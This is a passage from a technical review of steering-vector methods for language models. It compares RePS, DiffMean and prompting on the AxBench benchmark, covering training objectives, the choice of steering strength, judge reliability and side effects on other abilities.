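| Difference of averages, no extra weight | 1.62 | 0.91 | 1 : 1 |
| RePS positive half, averaged β⁺ | 2.52 | 1.40 | 1.4 : 1 |
| RePS positive half, summed β⁺ | 519 | 359 | 200 : 1 |

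(BiPO compares totals, so the longer response in this pair counts twice as much per unit of average log-probability.)

RePS uses the AdamW optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. This largely cancels any constant multiplier, so a loss of 359 would not make the training steps hundreds of times larger. It does not cancel the relative weights of the pairs, so with the summed version, pairs with long or very unlikely steered responses dominate the training. The sum also grows with the length of the response, which undoes the length normalisation in the positive half. In the example, β⁺/|yᶜ| is 2, so the loss contains twice the total log-probability of the steered response.

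The negative half would also have almost no effect on the direction, because its gradient has a weight of about 0.2 on each average, compared with 200 for the steered response in the positive half. In the averaged version, the weights are 0.2 and 1.06, so the removal of v could still influence the direction.

The published evidence doesn't settle which version produced the vectors. The formula supports the sum. Wu and colleagues also found that RePS and language-modelling vectors for the same concept point in similar directions. This fits the sum but would be unsurprising either way, because both objectives train on the same steered responses. However, they also tried leaving out the negative half and rejected this because of its performance. If β⁺ were around 200, leaving out that half should have changed very little. This favours the average, but only weakly, because they made these decisions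 on a development set of three concepts.

The README for Wu and colleagues' code gives training commands but not the formula, so whether β⁺ is a sum has to be checked in the code's loss function. If it is, the advantage of RePS over language modelling on the benchmark can hardly come from contrasting two responses. The different weighting of pairs or the different training settings would be more likely explanations.

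### Sampling the steering factor

At each training step, the program draws the steering factor α at random from a fixed list. For the Gemma-2 models the list runs from 2 to 20 in steps of 2, and for Gemma-3 from 20 to 200 in steps of 20. The lists used for testing add four values above the training range.

Wu and colleagues explain the choice by the size of the activations. A vector has to be long enough to affect the residual stream, whose typical length varies with the model and the layer. If α is always 1, v itself has to grow to the necessary length during training, and it may not get there at a given learning rate. In their runs, the learned vectors had lengths of roughly 20 to 30. They chose factors from 2 to 20, which move the activation by 40 to 600 units, to match the typical size of the activations.

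Sampling the factor α also trains the same v at different strengths. The vector has to make the steered response more likely both at a factor of 2, where the push is weak, and at 20, where a badly chosen direction would disrupt the text. The gradient on v is α times the gradient at the residual stream, so a step at 20 has ten times the influence of a step at 2 if the gradients at the stream are the same size.

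Without sampled factors, steering scores varied much more across the runs of the hyperparameter search. These runs differed in settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes, so sampling makes a good outcome less dependent on finding the right settings. The result does not measure how much two runs with identical settings differ. Bao and colleagues also describe factor sampling as a way to improve steering and reduce variance, but their own method trains the factor together with the direction.

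Sampling the factor changes both how large it is and how much it varies, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A fixed factor of 10 would also solve the length problem. Vectors trained at that one strength might work about as well, or they might fail when a user changed the factor.

Wu and colleagues used the same sampled factors for the language-modelling objective as for RePS. The scores they report for it therefore come from an improved version of the objective, and factor sampling cannot explain the difference between its scores and those of RePS.

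### The search for training settings

The 72 trial configurations for Gemma-2 combined two batch sizes, two learning rates, three options for the number of passes through the data, two dropout rates (dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training) and three layers. For Gemma-3, Wu and colleagues tried seven layers, which made 168 configurations. Each objective had the same number of trials. Including the other types of intervention, the search took about 1,000 runs.

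The development set has only three concepts because so many runs were needed. To choose them, Wu and colleagues drew ten concepts at random, trained a RePS vector for each, and kept the three whose scores across steering factors correlated best with the average. All three come from the concepts for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Choosing them with RePS vectors may have slightly favoured RePS.

These are the settings that the search selected for steering vectors. The last column assumes 72 training examples per pass.

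| Model | Objective | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | RePS | 0.04 | 6 | 18 | 216 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language modelling | 0.04 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RePS | 0.08 | 6 | 18 | 216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Language modelling | 0.08 | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| Gemma-3-12B | RePS | 0.08 | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Language modelling | 0.08 | 12 | 18 | 108 |
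| Gemma-3-27B | RePS | 0.04 | 6 | 18 | 216 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Language modelling | 0.08 | 12 | 12 | 72 |

On three of the four models, RePS received three to six times as many updates as language modelling. This is fair, because the search could have chosen longer training for either objective, but the vectors in the benchmark therefore differ in amount of training as well as loss function. Eighteen passes was the longest option available, so RePS might have improved further with more.

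The search is noisy. When Wu and colleagues repeated two configurations with three random seeds each, the highest steering scores differed by up to 0.05, so a setting that beat another by less than this on three concepts may not be better. They used a single seed for all the main experiments.

For Gemma-2, they also applied the chosen settings to layers outside the search. On the 2B model, the search covered layers 7, 9 and 10, but the benchmark includes layer 20. On the 9B model, it covered layers 16, 20 and 24, but the benchmark includes layer 31. Vectors at these later layers may therefore be further from their best performance than vectors at the searched layers.

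### What did not help

During development, Wu and colleagues tried several versions of RePS that were more complicated, but these gave worse results or no clear gain. To make the negative half of training more informative, they added pairs in which the instruction asked for the concept and the preferred response left it out. They wrote these instructions either by putting a direct order to include the concept before the request or by having another model blend the concept into it. They rejected all of these versions, along with training on the positive half alone.

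Leaving out the token that marks the end of a response, by contrast, raised the steering scores. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the judge models give longer answers higher scores. If so, the scores would have risen without any improvement in control.

Another group of experiments varied the strength of steering from token to token. A fixed strength at every prompt and response token may be more than necessary, and could make answers less fluent or relevant. Wu and colleagues trained a small extra component to choose the strength for each token, either as a continuous value or from a short list. Neither version improved the scores significantly. They also tried stopping the intervention after a certain number of tokens, changing its strength on a schedule, and applying it only when a probe detected too little of the concept. Adding noise to the vector during training and use helped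 slightly, but overall the gains were negligible.

Better-targeted data also brought very little improvement, and it added considerable cost. Wu and colleagues trained a vector, found the prompts on which it produced poor text, and had another language model analyse the failures and write new training examples. These experiments were exploratory and they report no scores for them, so the results suggest which ideas are unlikely to bring an easy gain but don't prove that those ideas cannot work.

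### The cost per concept, and larger interventions

Training takes five to eight minutes per concept, so the 500 concepts in one AxBench subset take between 42 and 67 hours on a single data-centre or workstation GPU. The work is easy to divide because each concept is independent. Generating and judging the test responses takes up to another five minutes per concept at AxBench's limit of 128 tokens, and five to ten minutes at the 768 tokens used for Gemma-3. Wu and colleagues put the cost of generating an AxBench dataset at less than one cent per concept.

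RePS requires many more passes through the model than DiffMean. Each RePS update needs four forward passes per pair, one for each response with the vector added and one for each with its direction removed. Over 18 epochs of 72 pairs, this makes 5,184 forward passes, each with a backward pass, compared with 72 forward passes for DiffMean. Both are small amounts of computation for one concept, so the gap would matter mainly to someone who wanted vectors for thousands of concepts.

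The RePS loss can also train interventions with more parameters than a single vector. Wu and colleagues used it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, and with LoReFT, a form of representation fine-tuning (ReFT) that applies a small learned transformation to the activations of some prompt tokens. They gave both a rank of 4, which is roughly the number of independent directions each can use. They applied both at four layers, with training factors between 0.2 and 2. Neither has a single direction to remove, so the negative half of the loss uses negative steering factors instead of the null intervention.

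## How the two score on AxBench

RePS vectors score about three times as high as DiffMean vectors on AxBench. Averaged over the benchmark's four combinations of model and layer, RePS scores 0.72 out of 2 and DiffMean 0.24, while instructions in the prompt score 0.89. Training vectors with a language-modelling objective, which uses no rejected responses, is enough to produce most of RePS's lead over DiffMean. The DiffMean scores also come from an earlier paper that used different data, so the lead isn't due only to the choice between averaging and training.

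### What the benchmark measures

AxBench's concepts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite an activation as the sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues these directions, publishes a short description of each, usually written by a language model. In the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues drew 500 descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Typical concepts are "References to rental services and associated equipment" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context".

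For each concept, the experimenter draws ten instructions at random from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests to chat models, such as one to explain natural selection. The steered model responds to every instruction at each of 14 steering factors, with each answer limited to 128 tokens. That makes 140 answers per concept and 70,000 per setting.

GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is, using a separate prompt for each rating. Wu and colleagues had tried a single combined prompt, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency rating because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments about the right subjects. The judge must explain its assessment before giving a number, which worked much better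 in their trials than asking for the number alone.

Since five of the ten instructions serve only to choose the factor, each published score for a Gemma-2 vector averages about 2,500 answers.

The overall score of an answer with concept, instruction and fluency ratings c, i and f is

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any rating is 0. Suppose all five test answers are fluent and on topic, but only two contain the concept, each with a rating of 1. Those two score 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, and the other three score 0, so the average is 0.6. An ordinary average of the same fifteen ratings would be 1.47, which would hide the fact that steering failed on most of the answers.

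### The scores

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

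The three middle rows are all steering vectors trained for the RePS paper. The first four columns are Gemma-2 models.

Since the ratings are whole numbers, an answer scores either 0 or at least 1. We can therefore use a method's average score to calculate limits on how often it succeeds. DiffMean's 0.297 means that at most 30% of its answers contained the concept, related to the instruction and were readable, even by the lowest passing standard. If every successful answer had perfect ratings, the share would be only 15%. For RePS in the same setting, the share is between 38% and 76%. In all four Gemma-2 settings, the lowest possible share for RePS is higher than the highest possible share for DiffMean, so RePS's lead comes at least partly from succeeding on more answers.

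Both methods do worse at the later layer of each model. Each setting has its own concepts, but those at the later layers are probably not harder, because the prompting scores barely differ between the two 9B settings (1.075 and 1.072) and rise slightly between the two 2B settings. DiffMean loses 40% of its score on the 2B model and 51% on the 9B model, while RePS loses 20% and 30%. Part of RePS's loss may come from training settings chosen at other layers.

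At layer 31, DiffMean scores 0.158, close to methods that hardly steer at all. An SAE direction scores 0.140, a direction from principal component analysis 0.104 and a linear probe 0.099. Part of each score may come from concepts that would have appeared without steering.

The Gemma-3 scores aren't comparable with the others because Wu and colleagues tested those models on only 100 concepts, allowed answers of up to 768 tokens and changed the training instructions. They left out BiPO because it had done poorly on the smaller models. They also report no DiffMean scores for Gemma-3, so the benchmark results for DiffMean stop at 9 billion parameters.

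### How much comes from the RePS objective

Scores for the language-modelling vectors divide RePS's lead over DiffMean into two parts. The first comes from training on the steered responses instead of averaging activations, and the second comes from using the RePS loss instead of the language-modelling loss.

| Setting | RePS minus DiffMean | Language modelling minus DiffMean | RePS minus language modelling | Share from language modelling |
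|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.459 | 0.366 | 0.093 | 80% |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.428 | 0.390 | 0.038 | 91% |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.570 | 0.466 | 0.104 | 82% |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.466 | 0.422 | 0.044 | 91% |

Language-modelling training accounts for 80 to 91% of the gain, and the RePS objective for the rest. The larger share includes the effects of factor sampling and of settings chosen for steering, as well as the loss function. In the AxBench paper, a vector trained with the same kind of loss scored 0.072, 0.001, 0.024 and 0.008, far below DiffMean. Bao and colleagues attribute this failure to training at a fixed factor of 1. The AxBench version also used a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.04 and 0.08 in the RePS paper, and Wu and colleagues chose its settings by how well the vector detected concepts, because they lacked the computing resources to do more.

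Another trained method, rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), did well in the AxBench paper. It trains one vector both to detect the concept and to make responses that contain it more likely. During training, the strength of the intervention depends on how strongly the text activates the vector. At test time, the method adds the vector at a selected strength, as DiffMean does. ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, 0.509, 0.630 and 0.401. Its lead over DiffMean equals 73% and 77% of RePS's lead on the 2B model, and 54% and 52% on the 9B model. So a lead at least half as large as RePS's appears within a single study, where both methods used the same texts and judge. This is stronger evidence for training than any comparison between the two papers.

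Paired data, a preference loss and a tuning budget aren't enough to guarantee a higher score than DiffMean. BiPO also uses a preference loss, and it had the same training pairs and number of trial configurations as RePS, but it scored below DiffMean in three of the four settings. The gap was 0.005 at layer 20 of the 2B model and about 0.1 at the two earlier layers.

The RePS objective has a small but fairly consistent advantage over language modelling. Wu and colleagues compared the two losses on steering vectors, LoRA and LoReFT, and RePS won 11 of the 12 comparisons on Gemma-2 and five of the six on Gemma-3. With a single training seed, no one of these differences would mean much on its own, but RePS would be unlikely to win that often by chance. The individual Gemma-3 margins for steering vectors are 0.011 and 0.041, and each score averages only about 500 answers, so either margin could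 be due to chance.

The RePS advantage is also more than twice as large at layers included in the hyperparameter search (0.093 and 0.104) as at layers outside it (0.038 and 0.044). The RePS settings may transfer to other layers less well than the language-modelling settings do, or any objective may help less at later layers.

The results also depend on how the steering factor is trained. Bao and colleagues learned the factor together with the direction, while still adding the vector at every token. This raised the language-modelling score from 0.663 to 0.736 at layer 10 of the 2B model and from 0.788 to 0.821 at layer 20 of the 9B model. The preference objective's scores hardly changed, reaching 0.769 and 0.886, so its advantage over language modelling shrank to 0.033 and 0.065. On these figures, language modelling achieves 93% and 88% of the preference objective's gain over DiffMean.

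On Qwen2.5-32B, the language-modelling objective scored 0.798 and RePS scored 0.947 with sampled factors. With a learned factor, the scores were 0.919 and 0.982. GPT-4o-mini wrote both responses in each training pair, so a difference in authorship can't explain RePS's advantage on this model. Some of that advantage may come from RePS working better with randomly sampled factors, since the gap shrinks by more than half when the factor is learned.

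### Whether DiffMean had a fair test

Wu and colleagues copied the DiffMean scores from the AxBench paper. DiffMean has no training objective, but their table lists it under the language-modelling objective, and they write that every steering method in AxBench follows that objective. Taken literally, the label implies that changing the loss raised the score from DiffMean's 0.297 to RePS's 0.756, but the vector trained by language modelling in the same table scores 0.663.

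Copying a score is reasonable if the benchmark gives similar results across studies. LoRA and LoReFT allow a partial check because both papers trained them with the language-modelling loss. Their scores rose on the 2B model and fell on the 9B model by 0.02 to 0.08, even though the RePS paper used different settings and sampled the factor. Shifts of that size are far too small to explain the gap of 0.43 to 0.57 between RePS and DiffMean. They would matter for comparing RePS with language modelling, but those two scores come from the same study.

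However, the language-modelling steering vector's score rose from 0.024 to 0.788 at layer 20 of the 9B model after Wu and colleagues changed how they trained it. A baseline's poor score can therefore reflect its set-up more than the method. Wu and colleagues did not make a similar second attempt with DiffMean in the RePS paper.

DiffMean's missing tuning budget matters less than it might seem, because most of the 72 configurations tried for each trained vector varied settings that DiffMean doesn't have, such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. The search also varied the layer, but on Gemma-2 the benchmark fixes the layer for every method, so RePS gained no advantage there. An equivalent search for DiffMean would vary the tokens averaged, the negative texts and the range of strengths.

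The two methods set steering strength differently. In the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues scaled DiffMean to length 1, then multiplied it by the steering factor and by the largest activation along the vector in a separate set of texts. RePS vectors keep their trained length and are multiplied by factors from 2 to 50. Each method has 14 strengths to choose from, but the ranges differ. A wider or finer range might help DiffMean, but the published scores don't show by how much.

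The data are a more serious concern, because DiffMean was never given RePS's matched pairs, and these papers don't show how those pairs would affect its scores. Xenos and colleagues computed new DiffMean vectors on AxBench data, and their filter raised the scores by about 0.3 points. An improvement of that size would close most of the gap between DiffMean and language modelling in the four Gemma-2 settings. Their models and concepts were different, so the numbers can't simply be added, but they suggest that 0.24 is a low estimate of what averaged activations can achieve.

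Bao and colleagues reprint the scores of 0.297 and 0.322, marked as taken from the AxBench paper. They also copy the Gemma-2 scores for RePS and for language modelling with sampled factors, so their paper doesn't replicate the comparison. Their new runs on Qwen2.5-32B don't include DiffMean.

### What happened when researchers revisited sparse autoencoders

SAE directions, the main target of the AxBench paper, averaged 0.165, and DiffMean beat them on 52 to 64% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Bao and colleagues cite a later SAE score of 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model, from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025). The original AxBench scores for that layer and model were 0.191 for SAEs and 0.322 for DiffMean. If the test conditions match, choosing better directions from the SAE's dictionary was enough to reverse the ranking.

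In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench relied on poor descriptions of the SAE directions. They matched the directions to tags users gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, they report steering results close to AxBench's published LoRA result but below prompting. They use AxBench's published baselines and reproduce only those for SAEs and prompting, so they add no new DiffMean result to support the original.

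Their test is also easier for SAEs in one respect. Before steering, they discard directions that score low on a measure that predicts steering ability, then keep the 50 best matches between a direction and a label. AxBench does not filter out concepts that are hard to steer. The scores from their test therefore reflect what the best SAE directions can do, rather than how well a method handles concepts that someone else chose.

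Jørgensen and Hansen seem to be mistaken in criticizing AxBench for applying a single steering factor to all features, since the AxBench paper describes choosing the factor separately for every concept. They do improve on the selection procedure by using 20 instructions and repeatedly splitting them into different selection and test sets. Five answers are a small sample for comparing 14 factors, so AxBench will sometimes pick a poor factor by chance. This probably lowers scores most for vectors that work only within a narrow range of strengths.

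Inaccurate concept descriptions do much less harm to the comparison between DiffMean and RePS than to comparisons with SAEs. If a description is wrong, the SAE direction represents something other than the concept being tested. DiffMean and RePS both get their vectors from text that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the description, so they can learn the stated concept even when it doesn't match the original SAE direction.

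### How close the vectors come to prompting

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt for each concept, sometimes with examples. The prompt tells the model to include the concept even if it seems out of place. The prompt goes before the instruction, and the activations stay unchanged. Prompting has no steering factor, so it needs no step to select one.

RePS beats prompting only at layer 10 of the 2B model, by 0.756 to 0.698. It reaches 82 or 83% of the prompting score at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models and on both Gemma-3 models, and 58% at layer 31 of the 9B model. DiffMean reaches 15 to 43%. RePS therefore brings steering vectors much closer to prompting, but prompting remains clearly better at inserting a topic on larger models. The Gemma-2 prompting scores in the RePS paper are identical to those in the AxBench paper, so this comparison also uses scores from two studies.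 On Gemma-3, Wu and colleagues ran both RePS and prompting themselves, and prompting leads by about 0.26 to 0.28.

Bao and colleagues got a similar result on Qwen2.5-32B, where prompting scored 1.060 and RePS 0.947. Learning the factor along with the direction raised the vector's score to 0.982, reducing the gap to about 0.08.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline because these models were trained to follow instructions. That training helps explain prompting's high scores, but someone who wants the model to mention a concept can take advantage of it without training anything further. The objection is stronger when the aim is to study how a model represents concepts, or when a user is likely to override the prompt. AxBench's main steering test doesn't include such users.

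### Objections to the concepts and the judge

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatically written descriptions favour concepts tied to particular words and miss more abstract ones. Between 63 and 72% of the concepts concern ordinary text, and the rest concern code or mathematics. One concept is C and C++ syntax, such as data types and function definitions. The model has to work this into its answer to a general request, where it will rarely belong. Other descriptions, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", are so vague that a judge could find a match in almost any text.

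High scores on such a list show that a vector can insert specified content into unrelated answers, but they are weaker evidence that it can control behaviours such as sycophancy or refusal. The trained vectors might also have an advantage on concepts tied to particular words, because both losses directly reward making those words more likely.

GPT-4o-mini writes the benchmark's steered responses and steering prompts, and also rates the results. Language modelling and RePS train a vector to reproduce the way GPT-4o-mini works a concept into an answer. DiffMean uses the same responses but doesn't train the model to reproduce them. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher ratings to its own style, the trained vectors should benefit more than DiffMean. Ratings from a different model, or from people, would show whether this affects the ranking.

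A high instruction rating is easy to get because GPT-4o-mini, the judge, is prompted to consider only whether the answer relates to the instruction's topic, regardless of coherence or informativeness. The earlier comparison of a fixed asset to a protein could get the top rating for relating to finance, even though it leaves out most of what the user needed to know. Even an overall score of 2 therefore doesn't mean the answer is useful.

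One example in the AxBench paper has ratings that don't fit its text. The instruction asks about natural selection, and the concept is positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. Under strong steering, ReFT-r1 produced a passage about sunshine, picnics and laughter that never mentions evolution. The printed ratings are 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, but the first two should clearly be swapped. The same three ratings appear beside the previous example, so this may be a copying error rather than a bad judgement. The overall score would be 0 either way, but the printed ratings wrongly indicate that the passage lacked the concept, when it actually failed to follow the instruction.

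The judge may also favor longer answers, as Wu and colleagues suspected. When they prompted models and allowed longer answers, nearly all the models scored higher, and the average score peaked at 768 tokens. The 128-token limit on Gemma-2 restricts this effect, but a vector that makes the model less likely to stop could still gain an advantage over DiffMean on short answers.

Fluency ratings also seem to miss some visible differences. At very high steering factors, RePS vectors tended to produce coherent phrases, while language-modelling vectors produced repeated words and stray punctuation. But the judge's fluency scores for the two followed similar trends. Because there are only three possible ratings, broken phrases and repeated words can both get a 0, even though the broken phrases are closer to readable English.

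These problems make small differences hard to interpret, including some between RePS and language modelling. They are less likely to explain the gap between RePS and DiffMean, because DiffMean failed outright on at least 68% of its answers in every setting. Better data or a better choice of steering strength could still reduce that failure rate. A fair test would use the same pairs and the same judge for both methods.

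## Strength, token position and damage to other abilities

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared DiffMean and RePS using the same matched pairs and the same judge. For each AxBench concept, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same instruction, but only one contains the concept, so the two share a topic and an author. GPT-4o-mini then rated the steered answers on AxBench's three scales.

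RePS still inserted the concept about three times as strongly. The table shows how much ratings on a 0 to 2 scale changed from the unsteered model, for 50 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Steering factor | Concept gain | Instruction loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePS | 14 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Language modelling | 2 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| DiffMean | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
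| Prompting | – | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Mismatched data therefore can't be the main reason for DiffMean's weak steering, at least at this layer. DiffMean also reduced fluency more than RePS did, while inserting far less of the concept. It lowered the instruction rating less than RePS overall, but more for each point gained in concept score (0.84, against 0.52 for RePS and 0.12 for prompting).

These figures compare each method at a single strength. Yang and colleagues also varied the strength and plotted the concept rating against the average loss on eleven measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. Methods that learn the intervention generally did less damage for the same effect than methods that need no training, such as DiffMean. No steering method inserted more of the concept than prompting did without also doing more damage.

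They chose one factor per method and used it for all concepts, whereas AxBench chooses one per concept. Using a single factor is closer to how someone without a judge model would use a vector, but it may penalise a method whose best factor varies a lot between concepts.

The chosen factor worked less well in other languages. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, both methods inserted the concept about as strongly as in English, but instruction loss rose from 0.48 to 0.82 for RePS and from 0.27 to 0.61 for DiffMean. Fluency losses more than doubled. RePS kept 57% of its improvement in overall score and DiffMean kept 46%, while prompting kept all of its improvement.

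### What a steering factor measures

RePS worked best at a factor of 14 and DiffMean at 0.8, but their vectors differ in length, so RePS didn't necessarily push the activations 17 times as far. For example, a vector of length 25 with a factor of 14 moves an activation by 350 units, and so does a vector of length 350 with a factor of 1.

The effect of a 350-unit push depends on the activation. It is half the length of an activation 700 units long, but five times the length of one that is 70 units long. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports strength as a ratio:

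η = |α| × ‖v‖ / (average length of h at that layer)

A factor that works at one layer can therefore be too weak or too strong at another. The spread of activations can also differ greatly between models. The variances that Sadeghi and Becker report imply that activations in their Gemma model spread several hundred times as widely along each dimension as those in their Llama model.

Vectors with the same η can have different effects depending on their depth and direction. When Raj steered one behaviour at an η of 0.20, other behaviours changed by an average of about 0.036 in probability at 42% of the model's depth, but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths he tried. Random vectors with the same length and factor as his behaviour vectors had almost no average effect on the behaviour.

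As the factor rises, the instruction rating falls. Wu and colleagues found that the concept rating rises at first but later drops in the earlier layers. A plausible reason is that text that has started to break down no longer expresses anything clearly. The overall score therefore peaks at a moderate strength. For example, suppose an answer's concept, instruction and fluency ratings go from (0, 2, 2) to (1, 2, 2), then (2, 1, 2) and finally (2, 0, 1) as the factor rises. The overall scores are then 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.

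Yang and colleagues found that weak steering can even improve some abilities it isn't meant to affect, and that reversing the vector removes these gains or turns them into losses. This suggests that some side effects come from other content that the vector carries along with the concept, because if weak steering only disturbed the model, it should do about the same harm in either direction.

### The cost of choosing a factor for each concept

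AxBench needs 70,000 judged answers per model and layer mainly because it tests every concept at 14 factors. The chosen factor also depends heavily on the instructions used to select it.

Bao and colleagues repeated the RePS test at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with ten new random splits between selection and test instructions. The average score was 0.877, close to the published 0.892, but scores on single splits ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. The standard deviation of 0.021 is about half of RePS's lead over language modelling at the later layers of the two Gemma-2 models, so a small difference between two published scores may partly reflect how the instructions were split.

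Choosing and scoring on the same ten instructions raised the result to 1.022. On Qwen2.5-32B, the same change raised RePS from 0.947 to 1.138 and language modelling from 0.798 to 0.952. Some of this increase is not real, because chance tends to inflate the highest of 14 noisy scores. The rest is steering ability that is lost when the factor chosen from five answers is the wrong one. A user who could identify the best factor for every concept should expect a score between the two figures.

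### Training the factor together with the direction

The strength used in training also matters. When Wu and colleagues replaced a fixed training factor of 1 with factor sampling, the language-modelling vector's score rose from 0.072 to 0.663 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and from 0.024 to 0.788 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. However, they also changed other settings, such as the learning rate.

A rough calculation suggests that the larger factor probably mattered more than the higher learning rate. Optimisers of the Adam family move each coordinate of v by about the learning rate at every update, so each coordinate of the push αv changes by about the factor α times the learning rate. This is about 0.01 per update with a factor of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, and about 0.4 with a factor of 10 and the later rate of 0.04 on the 2B model. Of this fortyfold increase, the factor accounts for a tenfold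 change and the learning rate for a fourfold one.

Bao and colleagues tested this more cleanly by making the factor trainable and varying its starting size and learning rate, while keeping the direction's learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes fixed. The concept rating depended strongly on the factor's starting size and learning rate, and was best when both were moderately large. Factors can also be too large. On Qwen2.5-32B, sampling training factors from 60 to 600 gave overall scores of about 0.41 for language modelling and 0.56 for RePS, about half the scores from sampling factors from 20 to 200.

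Their method learns α and v together by gradient descent. Write Δα and Δv for the changes in one update. The push αv then changes by

Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

The first term comes from adjusting the strength, the second from adjusting the direction and the third from adjusting both at once. Bao and colleagues wanted all three to stay at a useful size as the model's width n (the number of coordinates in the residual stream) grows. Training would effectively stop changing the strength or the direction if a term shrank towards zero, and would become unstable if one grew without limit.

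They show that the two learning rates must then scale inversely with each other. In practice, they start each coordinate of v at a random value of about 1/√n and α at β√n, where β is a tuned constant. The learning rate for v shrinks in proportion to √n, and the learning rate for α grows in proportion to √n. For a width of n = 2,000 and β = 2, α starts at about 89 and v has a length of about 1, so each coordinate of the push starts at around 2. With α fixed at 1, each coordinate would start at around 0.02.

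The theory predicts how the settings should change with width but not their values, so someone still has to search for them. The grid for the Gemma models contains 192 combinations for each kind of vector, and the selected learning rates for the factor range from 0.01 to 20 across models and objectives. This search happens only once for each model and layer. After that, training produces a factor for each new concept without the user having to judge sample answers.

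Bao and colleagues estimate that the method saves computation once a user needs more than about 55 vectors. They get this number by dividing the additional search, up to 768 runs, by the 14 factors that a user would otherwise test for each vector. But this counts a training run as equal to testing one factor. By their own figures, training one vector on the 2B model takes 1.5 to 8 minutes, whereas testing a factor only requires generating a few short answers. The break-even point is probably well above 55, though the method is likely still worthwhile for someone who needs thousands of vectors.

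For the preference version, they used only the positive half of the RePS loss, because they wanted to insert concepts, not suppress them. With a trained factor, this version scored within 0.04 of full RePS on all three models. This suggests the negative half does little for inserting a concept, although Wu and colleagues rejected positive-only training in their own trials.

### Steering only four prompt tokens

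Full-sequence steering adds the vector at every token, including those the model generates. Bao and colleagues also trained vectors that act only on the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. With these vectors, the model generates its answer without further intervention, but attention in later layers still reads from the four altered tokens.

They chose these positions by testing several options on ten concepts. The table gives the highest overall score in each search, with the highest concept rating in brackets.

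| Tokens steered | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt and response tokens | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| All prompt tokens | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

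Steering the whole prompt gave the lowest overall scores but inserted the concept most strongly, so a vector can change the content of a response without acting on the response itself. Bao and colleagues suggest that steering the whole prompt makes the model attend less to the instruction. Steering only the first few prompt tokens has a weaker effect because they hold only formatting, which later tokens mostly don't attend to. The effect is stronger when steering the last few, which come directly before the answer. These are the best results from many settings on few concepts, so small differences between rows mean little.

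On the full benchmark, prompt-only vectors scored higher than full-sequence vectors under both training objectives, with small gains on the Gemma models and clearer ones on Qwen. With the preference loss, prompt-only vectors scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982 for full-sequence vectors. With the language-modelling objective, prompt-only vectors scored 0.758, 0.859 and 1.049.

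The preference-trained version also beat prompting on the 2B model (0.698) and on Qwen (1.060), but not on the 9B model (1.075). The lead on Qwen is only 0.042 and was measured on 100 concepts. Scores vary enough between concepts that this lead could easily be due to chance.

A good average score doesn't guarantee that a trained vector will work for a particular concept. In these runs, the standard deviation of scores across concepts was 0.32 to 0.40 for trained vectors, against 0.23 to 0.24 for prompting. The prompt-only language-modelling vectors on the 2B model failed completely on several concepts from code and mathematics, such as HTML markup and the symbols that end a comment in a program.

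For a 20-token prompt and a 128-token answer, prompt-only steering also adds 37 times less computation than full-sequence steering, because it changes 4 tokens instead of 148. This hardly matters in practice, since adding a vector at every token takes less than a millionth of the model's total computation.

### Why DiffMean does not transfer directly

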